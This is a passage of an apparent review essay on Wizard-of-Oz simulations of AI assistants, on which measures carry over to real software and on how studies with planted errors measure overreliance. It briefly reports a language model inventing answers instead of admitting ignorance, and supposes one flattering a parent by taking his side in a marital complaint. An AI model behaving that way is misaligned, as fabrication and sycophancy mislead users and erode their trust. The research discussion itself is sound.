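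All the differences in the table were statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but those tests treated each stretch of speech as independent evidence. The listening sessions alone produced about 40,000 stretches from 209 sessions, and a person who laughs easily contributes many of them. In the job interviews, the laughter figures amount to roughly 22 stretches with the automated robot and 111 with the wizard, so a few candidates who laughed often could account for much of the gap. A test that compared people would give a better measure of how certain the differences are.

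Another problem is that participants heard the operator's own voice through the robot's speaker, whereas the automated ERICA had a synthetic voice. People may have laughed more because they heard a human voice, regardless of what the operator said or how well the operator understood them. Data collection also took several years, during which circumstances changed. Elmers and colleagues trained programs to guess from a single stretch of speech whether a wizard had been operating the robot. The best were right 71 percent of the time for listening, where always guessing "wizard" would have been right 64 percent of the time, and 69 percent for interviews, where it would have been right about half the time. The programs relied mostly on loudness and pitch, which could also vary with the microphone or the room.

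A study with a different design makes it less likely that voices and changing circumstances explain everything. In *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System*, Thomason and Litman (2013) varied the real operator but kept users' beliefs about the operator constant. Users didn't know that a person was involved, but how they sounded and which words they chose still differed between the two conditions. They were therefore responding to something in the system's behaviour.

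Speech style matters even for an assistant that pays bills, because value conflicts often begin with something a person mentions in passing, and people mention more to a good listener. Ruth might chat to a wizard about her sister's news but give the finished product only short orders, in which case the simulation would exaggerate the problem. We shouldn't assume this, though, since people in the job interviews spoke in shorter stretches with the wizard than with the automated system.

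### What the wizard can see, hear and press

A wizard's equipment can considerably change how the simulated machine behaves. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) tested this in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Twenty-five people each had three five-minute conversations with it about ethical dilemmas, such as whether a pill that stops ageing should be allowed if only 5 percent of people can have it. Five novice wizards each operated the robot for five participants, using three sets of controls.

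With the most restricted set, the wizard had a fixed camera view and an automatic transcript of the participant's speech, and pressed buttons to send prepared replies. The second set also let the wizard hear the participant. With the third, the wizard wore a virtual reality headset and talked freely, while the robot transmitted their voice and copied their facial expressions.

Sound alone cut the average gap before a wizard's reply from 6.7 seconds, when wizards had to wait for the transcript, to 2.7 seconds. With the headset, the gap was 2.3 seconds. Participants spoke for 93 seconds in the restricted version, 106 when the wizard could hear them and 123 with the headset. The robot interrupted them at nearly 18 percent of the changes of speaker in the restricted version and about 6 percent with the headset, and some wizards said they felt rude.

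Participants also rated the robot's intelligence, and the average rose from 3.16 out of 5 with the restricted controls to 3.61 with sound and 3.95 with the headset, even though the same five people acted as wizards each time. Ratings of how clever or trustworthy an unbuilt assistant seems therefore partly reflect the wizard's interface. If trust follows the intelligence ratings, overreliance will vary with them too.

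Miniota and colleagues recommend the headset for more studies because they expect future robots to talk more naturally. They may be right, but they had no automated robot to compare with, so the experiment can't show which controls come closest to one. The headset also changed the voice, the face and the freedom to improvise all at once. Participants suspected a human operator more often with the headset. When the researchers asked afterwards, 42 percent suspected one in that version, and about half of those mentioned the voice. ERICA's operators had also used their own voices.

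Restricting the wizard has its own drawback, which Faust and Artstein could measure because the wizards who operated the Southern California interviewer had also interviewed people face to face. The typical participant said 4,432 words in person and 1,297 with the animated character. The wizards had only a fixed set of recorded lines, so they ran out of things to say and could not follow up on an interesting answer. The groups were not identical, though. Many of the people interviewed in person were military veterans, and the interviewers already knew who had shown signs of distress and asked them more questions. The fixed script was a fair imitation of the software the team planned to build, but for an assistant that can talk about anything for as long as the user likes, it would leave out most of the conversation in which people unintentionally reveal things about themselves.

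The advantage of a tightly restricted wizard is that software can take over the job. *Is a Wizard-of-Oz Required for Robot-Led Conversation Practice?* (Engwall, Lopes and Cumbal, 2022) studied a robot that leads conversations between adult language learners. The speech recogniser got 41 percent of the learners' words wrong, and human readers found 42 percent of the transcribed utterances incomprehensible or only partly understandable. A wizard who worked from those transcripts still picked an adequate or acceptable line for the robot 96 percent of the time. A statistical program that had learned from the wizard's earlier choices performed equally well. The wizard had to use the same faulty transcripts and choose from a fixed list of replies, which left little room for human abilities that the program lacked. The result is about the quality of the replies and does not show that learners behave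 the same way with a wizard and a program.

### Assistants built on language models

As of December 2026, direct comparisons between a wizard and a language-model assistant are rare, partly because researchers now tend to combine the two. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies of robots with language models, describes experimenters who approve each generated reply before the robot speaks, or who step in to correct it. This makes sessions safer but removes the errors a comparison would need to count.

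Other researchers still use a wizard alone. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (2025), professional coaches pretended to be an AI coach. The researcher wanted to study a future system that could coach as well as an expert, and expected that any program built for the purpose would soon be out of date. That is a sensible reason to use a wizard, but it leaves the study with no automated coach to check the results against.

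*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) compared a hidden human with a language model as the operator of a two-armed robot in a Barcelona laboratory. Seventeen people interacted with the robot when it was run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 17 when it was run by a human who typed the replies. Both operators used the same synthetic voice. Participants asked the robot about an imaginary university building and decided whether to hand it a parcel. Each task had two versions, and after every interaction participants guessed who was in control.

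They guessed right 71 times out of 136, or 52 percent, which is close to chance. Participants said "AI" about three-quarters of the time whoever was operating the robot, so the result doesn't mean that the two operators seemed alike and people were guessing at random. They took the human for an AI in 50 of 68 interactions and the AI for a human in only 15 of 68. This is encouraging for Wizard-of-Oz research because it suggests that people readily accept a typing human as a language model, at least when the voice is synthetic and the replies are slow.

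When they asked about the building, participants averaged between 10 and 12 exchanges with the human operator but fewer than 6 with the model, in roughly the same time. An artificial delay may partly explain the difference. To make the model seem human, the researchers held back its replies by one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, and participants complained of slowness more often with the model than with the person. The delay made the software as slow as the wizard, and possibly slower, which removed one of the main differences between a wizard and a real product.

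The study also recorded eight interactions, out of 64, in which the model invented an answer to a question that its document did not cover instead of saying that it didn't know. Invented answers like these cause overreliance, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone believed them. Participants knew they were taking part in a Turing test, in which the task is to tell a machine from a person, so they had more reason to examine every reply for clues than someone who just wants to find the right office. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind the models that companies now put into assistants, so even the count of these interactions may not apply to them.

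### Which measures carried over

Fear of negative evaluation and impression management came closest to carrying over from the wizard to the automated system. Gratch and colleagues found no difference between operators on either measure, with the uncertainty already described. In the language-learning study, the choice of replies from a fixed list also carried over. When ITSPOKE was automated, only some students still benefited from its response to doubt. Usability scores fell when software replaced the wizard. Speech rate, laughter and backchannels differed between the two versions of ERICA, and the number of exchanges differed between the human and the language model in Barcelona.

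These experiments suggest that a wizard study predicts results with real software better when the measure depends mainly on what people believe about the machine than when it depends on how well the machine recognizes, interprets and responds to speech. That gives some support to using a wizard to learn what people would be willing to ask of an assistant, including things they shouldn't, as long as they think no person is listening. The support is indirect, because none of the experiments compared how many improper requests people made to a wizard and to software. Overreliance depends on the machine's errors, and the wizard differed most from the software in its errors. The experiments provide hardly any evidence about value conflicts. How much people talk might affect how many private matters reach the assistant, but no one compared how the wizard and the software handled those matters.

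A team can improve on this without a finished product. When Drummond and Litman added answers from 19 students in wizard sessions to their large set of wizard data from 2007, the detector's score rose from 53.8 to 63.5. It rose to 65.8 when they instead added answers from 19 students in automated sessions. The difference is small and untested, but 19 sessions with a rough prototype take little effort and may be worth running if the team also keeps the sessions in which the prototype breaks down.

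## Exploratory simulations and the value conflicts they bring out

Most teams that simulate an assistant have no automated version to compare it with. They run an exploratory simulation, in which the wizard has some freedom to improvise and the researchers record whatever people do and say, hoping to find problems while they are still easy to fix. In two recent examples, the simulated assistant was similar to the home assistant that Ruth and Colin might buy. In one, researchers played a wellness assistant that parents shared for a month. In the other, a researcher played an agent that operates websites and can spend its user's money.

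### A family assistant with three people behind it

*From Chaos to Innovation* (Johnson, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes Nova, a simulated assistant. Nova stood in for a product that would help families organise their lives, set goals and reach a human expert when the software could not handle a problem. Bold Insight (2025), the research agency that worked on the study, says the company behind it was Panasonic Well, Panasonic's family wellness business.

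The researchers recruited ten families with children aged six to ten and a household income above $125,000, and nine finished the four weeks. Two parents took part from each household, except in one single-parent family. Before the four weeks began, the parents photographed a week's worth of calendars, planners and grocery lists and discussed them in a 90-minute interview. Each parent also scored six parts of life, including the relationship, parenting and money, from one to seven, and set goals in two of them.

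Each family then got its own channel in Slack, a workplace chat program, where the parents could write to each other and to Nova at any time. Once a week they met Nova there for an hour. When a parent asked for something, one researcher gave the request to ChatGPT or Gemini, a second edited and formatted the answer, and a third adapted it to what the team knew about the family and posted it under Nova's name. Each reply took about a minute, and several requests were often waiting. The researchers had asked families to be patient because the prototype would be slower than other AI.

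The conversations soon got tangled. In 20 minutes, one couple covered a search for a new home, holiday plans and potty training, with each parent taking the lead on different topics. Parents typed at the same time and answered messages out of order. A holiday discussion branched into weather, restaurants and local slang, and along the way a parent might mention a food preference that the family would expect Nova to remember permanently. The conversations became more tangled over the weeks as people returned to old topics.

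Johnson and colleagues took the problem to the engineers, who devised a way to automatically sort a running conversation into topics. The researchers mocked this up using each family's own topics and showed it to the participants, who were visibly relieved. The work led to four patent applications.

Some of the tangle may have come from the simulation. The researchers had told families not to use Slack's threads, which keep the replies to a message together. Chat programs based on language models lacked threads at the time, and the wizards were less likely to miss a request in a single stream of messages. But people who waited a minute for an answer also had time to raise other subjects. A fast assistant with threads would probably have had tidier conversations, though two parents would still have talked about different things at once. Allowing threads for one of the four weeks would have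 shown how much difference they made.

By the end of the second week, the families had worked out what Nova could do and begun to treat it more like a person. They used gendered pronouns for it, joked with it, asked it about itself and compared their relationship with it to their partner's. In the fourth week, scheduling conflicts forced the team to replace the people playing Nova. Participants noticed and were concerned, and some said Nova's style had changed. On the podcast Awkward Silences, Katie Johnson, Panasonic Well's head of research, recalled families asking who had broken the model. She was struck by how little had changed, since the researchers mostly copied, pasted and tidied text.

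Nobody had asked the families to look out for a change, so their reaction is good evidence that they cared how Nova spoke to them, but weaker evidence that they would become attached to the finished product. Larry Becker, Johnson's co-author, said on the podcast that the researchers added their own emotional intelligence and reading of the family to the model's answers, so the families may have grown fond of a perceptive person rather than the model. Johnson also said that in other experiments people had missed real changes to a model and suspected changes that hadn't happened.

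Nova could also connect families with a human helper. For one of the first two weeks, each family had to ask for the helper, and for the other, Nova offered one. Eight of the nine families never asked unprompted, but families accepted seven of the nine offers. The conversations averaged less than 15 minutes, and no family wanted longer ones.

This finding matters for overreliance because, if most families don't ask for a person even when one is available, a company can't count on its users to notice when a question is too hard for the software. The assistant has to detect this itself, and in the study people did that for Nova. Accepting was also easy because the family was in a study and didn't have to pay.

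### When partners want different things

An assistant shared by two people has to decide whose request comes first, whose account of a quarrel to believe and what to tell one person about the other. On the podcast, Johnson imagined two parents with deep-seated problems and a language model that takes one parent's side. The paper describes parents raising competing topics but no dispute over what Nova should do for them.

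The design of the study made such a dispute unlikely. Nova talked to each family in one channel that both parents could read, so Ruth would have seen the question if Colin had asked there where she had been. Both parents had also agreed to spend a month working on their family life in front of researchers. A couple in which one partner controls the other is unlikely to volunteer for that. If they did, the controlled partner would have good reason to say little in a shared channel.

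The study shows how readily a shared assistant brings out private matters. These couples had rarely made time to discuss their wellbeing, but during the month parents learned about their partner's low points and about support their partner had needed but never asked for. The researchers also revealed each parent's scores to the other during the interviews. Participants reported progress towards their goals, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much came from Nova and how much from the interviews, the coaches or simply paying attention for a month.

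Johnson and colleagues turned this into a product feature called Guided Weekly Reflection. The feature could cause trouble in a home where one parent would rate the marriage two out of seven and doesn't want the other to know. An easy way to test this would be to give each parent a private channel to the assistant as well as the shared one, and record what they ask the wizard to pass on, hide or find out.

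The participants were all parents, and they discussed their children with Nova. The children were affected but had no say. A child whose potty training becomes part of a family's permanent record has an interest in who can read it later.

The company also had an interest in users' relationships with Nova. Johnson and colleagues expected these relationships to have business value because they could "help users move into higher value areas of the service". Attachment could therefore earn the company money whether or not it helped the family. The researchers name emotional dependency and habitual overuse as risks. They recommend that assistants give people easy ways to stop using them, and they question whether companies should judge a product by its number of daily users. These are proposals for later, which the researchers did not test with the families.

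When the parents wanted different things, the third researcher settled the matter by choosing how to word the reply, so the study doesn't show whose side the assistant would take.

### What the wizards kept out

The researchers controlled every reply before the family saw it, which also removed the most likely causes of the harms they warn about. On the podcast, Johnson said they didn't want to risk the model saying something inappropriate that would ruin a budding relationship. That was the right way to treat people who were discussing their marriages, but the product would have to answer without three people checking its replies.

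Suppose a father complains in the channel that his wife is never home. A language model may agree with him, showing the tendency to flatter that Becker discussed on the podcast. A researcher who plays the assistant after interviewing both parents would soften the reply or suggest that the couple talk, so the log would contain no conflict.

Filtering did not prevent attachment and may have increased it by making the replies more considerate. The Nova study is therefore evidence that a family can grow fond of a well-behaved assistant in two weeks, but weaker evidence that they would grow fond of an ordinary one. It also can't show whether families would follow bad advice from an assistant they had grown fond of. Records of released chatbots are a better source of evidence on emotional dependence.

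The researchers could have collected some of the missing evidence by comparing each draft from ChatGPT or Gemini with the version they posted. They could then have counted how often the drafts took sides, ignored one parent or said something false, without showing the unedited drafts to anyone else. The paper reports no such count, but any team that edits a model's replies could make one with little extra work.

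### An agent that clicks and buys

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that operates a website by clicking, scrolling and typing, as a person does. The study came from Apple, and all 20 participants worked for the company. Fourteen were engineers, three were designers and three were product managers, and all of them had at least seen or read about such agents.

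Participants typed instructions into a chat window and watched a cursor, moved by a researcher in another room, carry them out. They thought aloud as they worked and could stop the "agent" with an interrupt button. Ten looked for holiday accommodation on Airbnb, and ten shopped on Apple's website. Each participant got five of the six kinds of task the researchers had devised.

| Situation | Holiday rental | Online shop |
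|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous order | Find a trip to Springfield (there are several) | Learn about Apple TV (several products share the name) |
| Agent succeeds | Find a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog | Find a yellow iPad for a niece |
| Agent gets stuck in a loop | Show only waterfront homes under $500 a night | Compare it with an iPad mini of the same colour |
| Agent makes a wrong choice | Picks the wrong dates | Picks the wrong warranty option |
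| Spending money | Pay for the reservation | None |
| Contacting a person | None | Opens a chat with customer service |

Participants disagreed about how much the agent should decide for itself. One compared it to a personal assistant, who would know which city the boss was in without asking. Another didn't want it to guess between two products, because a user taken straight to one might never learn that the other existed. A third minded a wrong guess only when the two possibilities were very different. Some suggested that the agent could consult the user's calendar or past behaviour, if it had permission. Users would then have fewer questions to answer but less privacy, and they will disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

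Participants also wanted the agent's actions to be visible at all times, but they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch closely in real life, because the agent would save them little time if they had to watch it. They asked instead for progress reports, a summary at the end, or a plan beforehand that marked the risky steps. One participant pointed out that an interrupt button is no use to someone who isn't looking at the screen. This is a concern for any company that relies on its customers to catch the agent's mistakes.

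When the agent got stuck or made a mistake, many participants pressed the button and wanted to give it a new order. They also asked for a way to go back one step without starting again, and one wanted a map of the choices the agent had made. They were more forgiving of errors when they were only exploring. Cheng and colleagues planted the wrong dates and the wrong warranty, so they could have counted how many people caught these errors, but the paper gives no count. A count might not reflect use at home anyway, because these participants were watching a cursor and commenting on it aloud, which probably made them far more attentive than they would be there.

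Participants agreed most about risk. They wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. One wanted it to log in, enter the payment details and stop before the final click. They expected to be more relaxed about small sums. One thought people wouldn't hesitate to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had got the first few orders right. Ruth approved the fraudulent gas bill after a similar run of small payments that went well.

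Participants were also nervous about the agent contacting other people. When it moved to call customer service, one participant found it "a bit scary" and thought it should first have asked whether this was a good time. Another never wanted an agent to open their health app. The study doesn't include the views of the people being contacted, such as the customer service worker or the owner of the holiday home, who might also object to dealing with a machine.

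### Did the simulation validate the taxonomy?

Before the simulation, Cheng and colleagues had drawn up a taxonomy of what designers of such agents should consider. They reviewed nine agents, tried the available ones for 30 minutes each, and revised the taxonomy after interviewing eight practitioners. The final version had 21 subcategories in four groups, covering the user's instructions, the agent's explanations, the user's control over the agent, and what users understand about its abilities and risks. They concluded that the simulation validated all 21 subcategories and revealed no new ones.

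The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers had designed the tasks to reflect conditions in the taxonomy, and people will talk about errors if an agent makes mistakes in front of them, and about risk if it spends money.

The analysis also started from the taxonomy. The first author sorted 612 quotes into the 21 subcategories while looking for any that didn't fit. The second author checked 103 of them and initially classified 19 differently, but after discussion the two agreed that only one was in the wrong place. Two members of the research team could therefore agree on how to use the list, but this is little evidence that the list is complete, because headings as broad as "contextual factors" and "risks" cover almost any remark.

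Cheng and colleagues say their taxonomy leaves out an important subject, accessibility for disabled people. Their simulation hadn't revealed that omission, so it could have missed others.

The test had some value, since a subcategory might have attracted no quotes, and safety came close. The second author's sample included five quotes from every subcategory except safety, which had three in total. Safety covers the orders an agent should refuse and the defences it needs against misuse. No task gave people a reason to try misusing the agent, so three quotes out of 612 don't show that they have no interest in doing so. A team worried about Colin would therefore learn almost nothing from this study.

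In a fairer test, people from outside the company would bring their own errands. Someone who had never seen the taxonomy would then group the quotes from scratch, and the researchers would compare the resulting list with the original. Cheng and colleagues call their work exploratory and invite others to extend the list. It is still a useful set of reminders for designers.

### Help that gets in the way

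Good advice can also fail if it arrives while the user is busy with something else. Consumer Reports' *Students at Carnegie Mellon University Enhance AI Interactions Through User Trust* describes a test for the American consumer organisation in which five people called a simulated customer service line. As they talked, a wizard texted them tips and facts about the company's policies. Most found the tips valuable, but all five found the messages overwhelming during the call.

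Five people is a tiny sample, but this result would probably carry over to a real product. Better software would not remove the difficulty of reading and talking at the same time. When the students moved the tips to before the call or into a typed chat, ten participants responded better to them.

They then tried an agent that made the call itself. In one round, only half of the participants noticed its deliberate mistakes, yet in the next, 70 percent wanted it to handle calls without supervision, because having to listen in defeated the purpose. One participant said that hearing a human employee talk to the AI felt like "playing God".

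The students responded with a design that asks the customer to confirm key steps through notifications and puts the employee on hold if the customer doesn't answer. This protects the customer but burdens the employee, and the students don't report testing it with people who answer such calls for a living.

Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, simulated assistants meant to make people think harder. Twenty mechanical designers had to produce a bracket for a ship's engine, using software that generates parts from a list of requirements. For five of them, a wizard typed questions for a synthetic voice to read out, but gave no answers. Another five got prompts to plan and sketch, along with suggestions. Five had an expert who could help in any way short of telling them what to do, and five had no help. The average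 scores, out of five, were 4.0 for the group that was asked questions, 3.2 for the group prompted to plan and sketch, 3.4 for the group with an expert and 1.0 for the group with no help.

The gap is large, but the helpers knew the software well and could see the designer's screen. The researcher who played the first two assistants also had a list of common mistakes from an earlier study. The scores therefore measure what a good tutor can do, and a program would first have to learn to spot the mistakes.

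In one failure, a designer had set up the forces on the bracket correctly. The assistant asked what would happen if the forces were wrong, and the designer lost confidence and changed them for the worse. So an assistant designed to prevent overreliance caused it in this case. This could easily happen with a finished product, because a pointed question from a source that seems well informed can sound like a correction.

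Other designers made the opposite mistake and trusted their own judgment too much. One explained a faulty set-up to the assistant and became more convinced of it. Two in the planning group repeatedly followed their own intuition instead of fixing errors the assistant had pointed out. The questioning assistant's refusal to answer also caused a mild value conflict. Two of the five designers who used it asked it something early on, got a question back and stopped asking. Most of the five still appreciated its questions, although one thought only a quarter of them had helped.

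### What people did and what they only said

These studies recorded people's behaviour, even if the situations were artificial. One recording shows a designer undoing a correct setting out of misplaced trust. Apple's participants pressed a button when the agent went wrong, and the families in the Nova study did not use human help until Nova offered it.

Much of the rest is opinion. The families said Nova would be worth $82 a month with human help and $37 without, but nobody had to pay either price. The Apple employee who talked about pizza was in the shopping group, which had no payment task, so they had not watched the agent spend money. Participants worried about giving an agent access to their health data or microphone, but no task tested whether they would refuse.

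The difference matters most where people's wishes conflict. Apple's participants said they wanted to approve risky steps but didn't want to watch the assistant. Their answers can't show which wish they would follow on a busy evening, when the fortieth approval request appears. A study that combined Nova's four-week length with Apple's payment task would be better than either study alone, because researchers could see whether people still read what they approve in the last week.

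Value conflicts between people are the least well documented. None of these studies recorded one partner using the assistant against the other, or asked a third party to judge what the assistant had done. The evidence is mainly researchers' predictions and a few participants' unease. This is enough to justify testing for such conflicts, but not to estimate how often they would occur.

### Whether anyone checked the decisions in real use

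None of the four projects reports checking its design decisions against a product in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues deliberately recommended no particular design, so they had no decision to check. Gmeiner and colleagues end with suggestions for future systems. The Carnegie Mellon students tested each redesign in the next round, but those rounds were also simulations, using wizards, storyboards and a recorded call.

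Nova got furthest in development. Johnson and colleagues write that the weekly reflection went into a functioning product, but they give no figures on its use. The people who welcomed the topic-sorting mock-up had already spent a month with their topics mixed together. A separate survey of 100 pairs of people tested only how they ranked areas of wellness and related activities, not attachment or conflicts between partners.

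The researchers had used wizards partly because language models couldn't follow several people in one conversation. Johnson said on the podcast that about a year later, in the middle of a session, her team discovered that the models now could. So the next round of research could leave more of the work to the software and let more of its mistakes reach participants.

In January 2025 Panasonic announced Umi, a family assistant with a shared dashboard and human support, for release in the United States that year. Its features match Nova's so closely that it is probably the product the researchers had in mind. Umi was to run on Anthropic's Claude, whereas Nova's drafts came from ChatGPT and Gemini, so even the unedited drafts would have been an imperfect guide to Umi's behaviour. With a released product, Panasonic could measure what share of families ask for a person without prompting and compare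 it with the one in nine that did so in the simulation.

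## Experiments on overreliance with planted errors

To measure how often people let an assistant's mistakes through, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. Participants' own accounts of how they supervise the assistant aren't reliable enough. Few teams that use wizards plant errors. As Jansen and Colombo point out in *Wizard of Errors*, Riek's 2012 review of robot experiments found deliberate errors in only two of 54 (3.7 percent).

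### Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling. Researchers usually measure overreliance by the share of wrong outputs that people accept, but this figure means little without the share of correct outputs that they reject.

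Suppose Ruth's assistant prepares 20 payments, and four of the bills are fraudulent. If she refuses all 20, she accepts no wrong outputs, but the assistant is useless to her. Approving all 20 means she rejects no right outputs but also pays the four fraudulent bills. With a warning on the screen, she might refuse three of the four fraudulent bills and two of the 16 genuine ones, which means she accepts 25 percent of the wrong outputs and rejects 12.5 percent of the right ones. The team needs both figures to decide whether the warning is worth having.

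People can also accept a wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake on their own. To separate this from reliance, some researchers ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch to the assistant's. With numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far people move toward the assistant's answer. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 from the assistant and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

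Overreliance is harder to score with language models, because a long answer can be partly right and a user may keep one paragraph and drop another. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing drafts with final texts sentence by sentence and recording whether people open the sources. Where no answer is simply correct, they suggest checking whether users got what they wanted, if necessary days or weeks later. An assistant that pays bills is therefore much easier to test for overreliance than one that advises couples.

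### Advice to data analysts

*How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023) found overreliance without planting any errors. Thirteen analysts, who all rated their own programming and statistics skills at least four out of five, spent about 75 minutes using football data to work out whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. A panel beside their work showed suggestions, such as taking a player's age into account, usually with the code to do it. A wizard in another room watched the analyst's screen and either picked one of 32 prewritten suggestions or had ChatGPT draft a new one, sometimes correcting the draft before sending it.

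Each analyst saw about 12 suggestions. Analysts adopted 47 (52 percent) of the 91 planning suggestions they could have built into their work. Nobody can tell how much of this was overreliance, because the wizard tried to give only good advice and the question has no single right answer. The researchers had taken the question from an earlier project in which 29 teams analysed the same data separately. The wizard also made fewer suggestions of the kinds that an analyst kept ignoring, which probably raised the adoption rate.

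The evidence of overreliance comes from observing and interviewing the analysts. Some took suggestions without examining them. One, a doctoral student in atmospheric sciences, said the assistant had made her a "clicking machine". She had found one suggestion very convincing but didn't know enough statistics to tell whether it was sound. Another analyst distrusted the code for a new variable and checked every line. If the wizard had put a mistake in that code, the researchers could have counted how many analysts found it.

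### The same adviser as a chatbot and as a person

*Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) measured how readily people gave up their own answers. In a typed chat, 48 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions about wilderness survival, such as how to tell whether an unfamiliar plant is safe to eat. Half were told that their adviser was a chatbot called COCCO, and half that he was a human researcher called Hugo. An experimenter sent the messages for both, following the same script. The adviser contradicted people on up to half of the questions, whether their answer was right or wrong, and then let them change it.

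| When the adviser contradicted them | Changed their answer: chatbot | Changed their answer: human |
|---|---|---|
| Without a hint | 50% of 86 | 12.8% of 94 |
| With a hint they had not asked for | 72.6% of 106 | 47% of 100 |
| After they had asked for a hint | 83.3% of 12 | 50% of 6 |
| All contradictions | 63.7% of 204 | 31% of 200 |

These figures measure compliance, which includes both overreliance and good decisions. Dropping a wrong answer when the adviser objects is a good decision, and Amiot and colleagues don't report how many of the abandoned answers were right. In the chatbot group, people who changed their answers more often tended to think they had scored worse, so some may have followed advice they doubted.

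Amiot and colleagues use that finding to dismiss another explanation, that people followed COCCO because they thought the experiment was a test of the chatbot and wanted to cooperate. The finding doesn't rule this out, because a cooperative participant might follow a chatbot's advice while believing it to be bad.

COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about 12, because the experimenter typed most of Hugo's messages by hand. Hugo also had a smiling photograph, a profile identifying him as a member of the research team, and more varied phrasing. The frame probably caused some of the gap, but these other differences make it impossible to tell how much. If it did, a Wizard-of-Oz study whose participants suspect a hidden person will underestimate how readily people follow the real assistant.

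Both rates might have been higher if participants had received the advice before answering. They always gave their own answer before the adviser contradicted them, and Amiot and colleagues list making an initial decision among the ways to reduce overreliance.

### Mistakes that wizards avoid

A study with planted errors needs a wizard who is willing to make them. With the tool from *Wizard of Errors*, the designer prepares the correct label and four kinds of failure for each object the simulated program might be shown. The program can label sugar as something similar, such as salt, or as something unrelated, such as a carrot. It can also respond to the wrong part of the picture or give no answer. The wizard sets a target accuracy, and the tool shows the accuracy so far.

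Ten design students acted as wizards for an imaginary kitchen counter that recognises ingredients. They watched a video of 12 ingredients going into bowls, aiming first for 50 percent accuracy and then for 70 percent. They averaged 59 and 69 percent. At first they hesitated to make mistakes, and later they mostly chose ones a person might make. They hardly ever picked the unrelated label. One student found it "weird" to give no answer when the ingredient was obvious. The students got coconut oil wrong 85 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for the other ingredients, and one explained that they had never used it.

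The students also gave their wrong answers lower confidence scores, whereas a real program can score its wrong answers as high as its right ones. If a wizard did this in front of users, the low scores would alert them to each mistake, and they would accept fewer errors than they would from the product. The students' preference for sensible mistakes would lead users to accept more errors, since people are more likely to overlook salt labelled as sugar than a carrot labelled as sugar.

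Jansen and Colombo suggest letting the wizard identify the right answer while software inserts errors at random, in proportions the team sets beforehand. A team could do the same with Ruth's assistant by writing several wrong assessments of a gas bill in advance and letting software choose who receives which one, and when. The trial of *Wizard of Errors* included no users, so it provides evidence about how people imitate a faulty machine but doesn't show how people respond to one.

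### How speed and error rate affect reliance

Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *To Use or Not to Use*, simulated an AI tool with software instead of a wizard, so they could set its speed and error rate exactly. Their analysis covers 508 people who played an online paint-by-numbers game, in which they had to colour a grid of 225 squares correctly in four colours. Players could colour the grid by hand or use "Assisted Fill", which coloured all of it after a wait, and then find and correct any squares it got wrong. The wait ranged from 0 to 210 seconds, and the error rate from zero to 75 percent, which is what random colouring would produce.

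Each person did one grid by hand and one with the tool, after learning how long the tool would take and how many errors to expect. They then said how long they would wait for a tool with this error rate, and how many errors they would accept from a tool with this wait. Because the researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, they could calculate the best answers from each person's times. One person took 180 seconds by hand and 50 seconds to correct the tool's mistakes. The tool would therefore have saved time with any wait under 130 seconds, but this person was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

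Qiao and colleagues define overreliance as using the tool when working by hand would be quicker. Nobody could finish with a wrong square, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people accept wrong output.

People chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or both slow and inaccurate. They used a middling tool too little. They overrelied on the tool when it was almost instant but got at least half of the squares wrong, and when it made few mistakes but took two minutes or more. Two-thirds said they had estimated the times involved, but they chose barely better than people who hadn't.

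The form of the questions may have contributed to the overuse of the fast, inaccurate tool. The overuse appeared when people named the longest wait they would accept. When they named the highest error rate they would accept from a tool with little or no wait, they were generally too strict. If zero seconds was the lowest wait they could name, even someone who would never use a tool with 75 percent errors would have been counted as willing to use an instant one.

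The experiment still matters for Wizard-of-Oz studies because a human wizard tends to be slow and careful, while a language model often answers quickly and makes more mistakes. Participants in a wizard study may give up on a useful assistant or wait too long for it, but they won't be tempted by an instant draft that takes longer to fix than to write from scratch.

Amiot and colleagues list deliberate delays among the ways to reduce overreliance, which fits the expectation that a slow wizard makes overreliance look rarer. A team can reduce this bias by preparing replies in advance, as Gu and colleagues did. It can also measure the bias by sending all participants the same planted errors, after two seconds for half of them and after 20 seconds for the rest.

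### Fifty decisions in a row

Experiments on overreliance often ask for 20 to 50 similar decisions, and tired participants may stop thinking. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues) tested whether the length of these experiments causes some of the overreliance found in them. In the study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five. A simple program suggested an answer, and exactly one suggestion in every five was wrong. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

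For people who did everything in one session, the fitted rate of overreliance rose from about 47 percent of wrong suggestions in the first block of five to about 60 percent in the last. They also sped up, from roughly 24 seconds per biography to 10. The researchers had shuffled the order, so harder biographies at the end can't explain the rise.

Short sessions didn't reduce overreliance, which they should have done if fatigue was the cause. In one analysis, the people with ten sessions accepted more wrong suggestions on average, but in another the difference wasn't significant. Their overreliance fell slightly over time if they saw only the program's suggestions, and rose if they also saw explanations. With 47 people split among four groups, these patterns could easily be noise. The short sessions may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were.

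Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cause is unclear. People may have grown tired of the task, or they may have come to trust a program that was right four times out of five. The distinction matters for a team testing Ruth's assistant because boredom with an artificial task would exaggerate overreliance in the laboratory, whereas trust built up by good answers would also develop in her kitchen. The team should report the acceptance rate for early and late errors separately, because an average over the whole session would not show the change.

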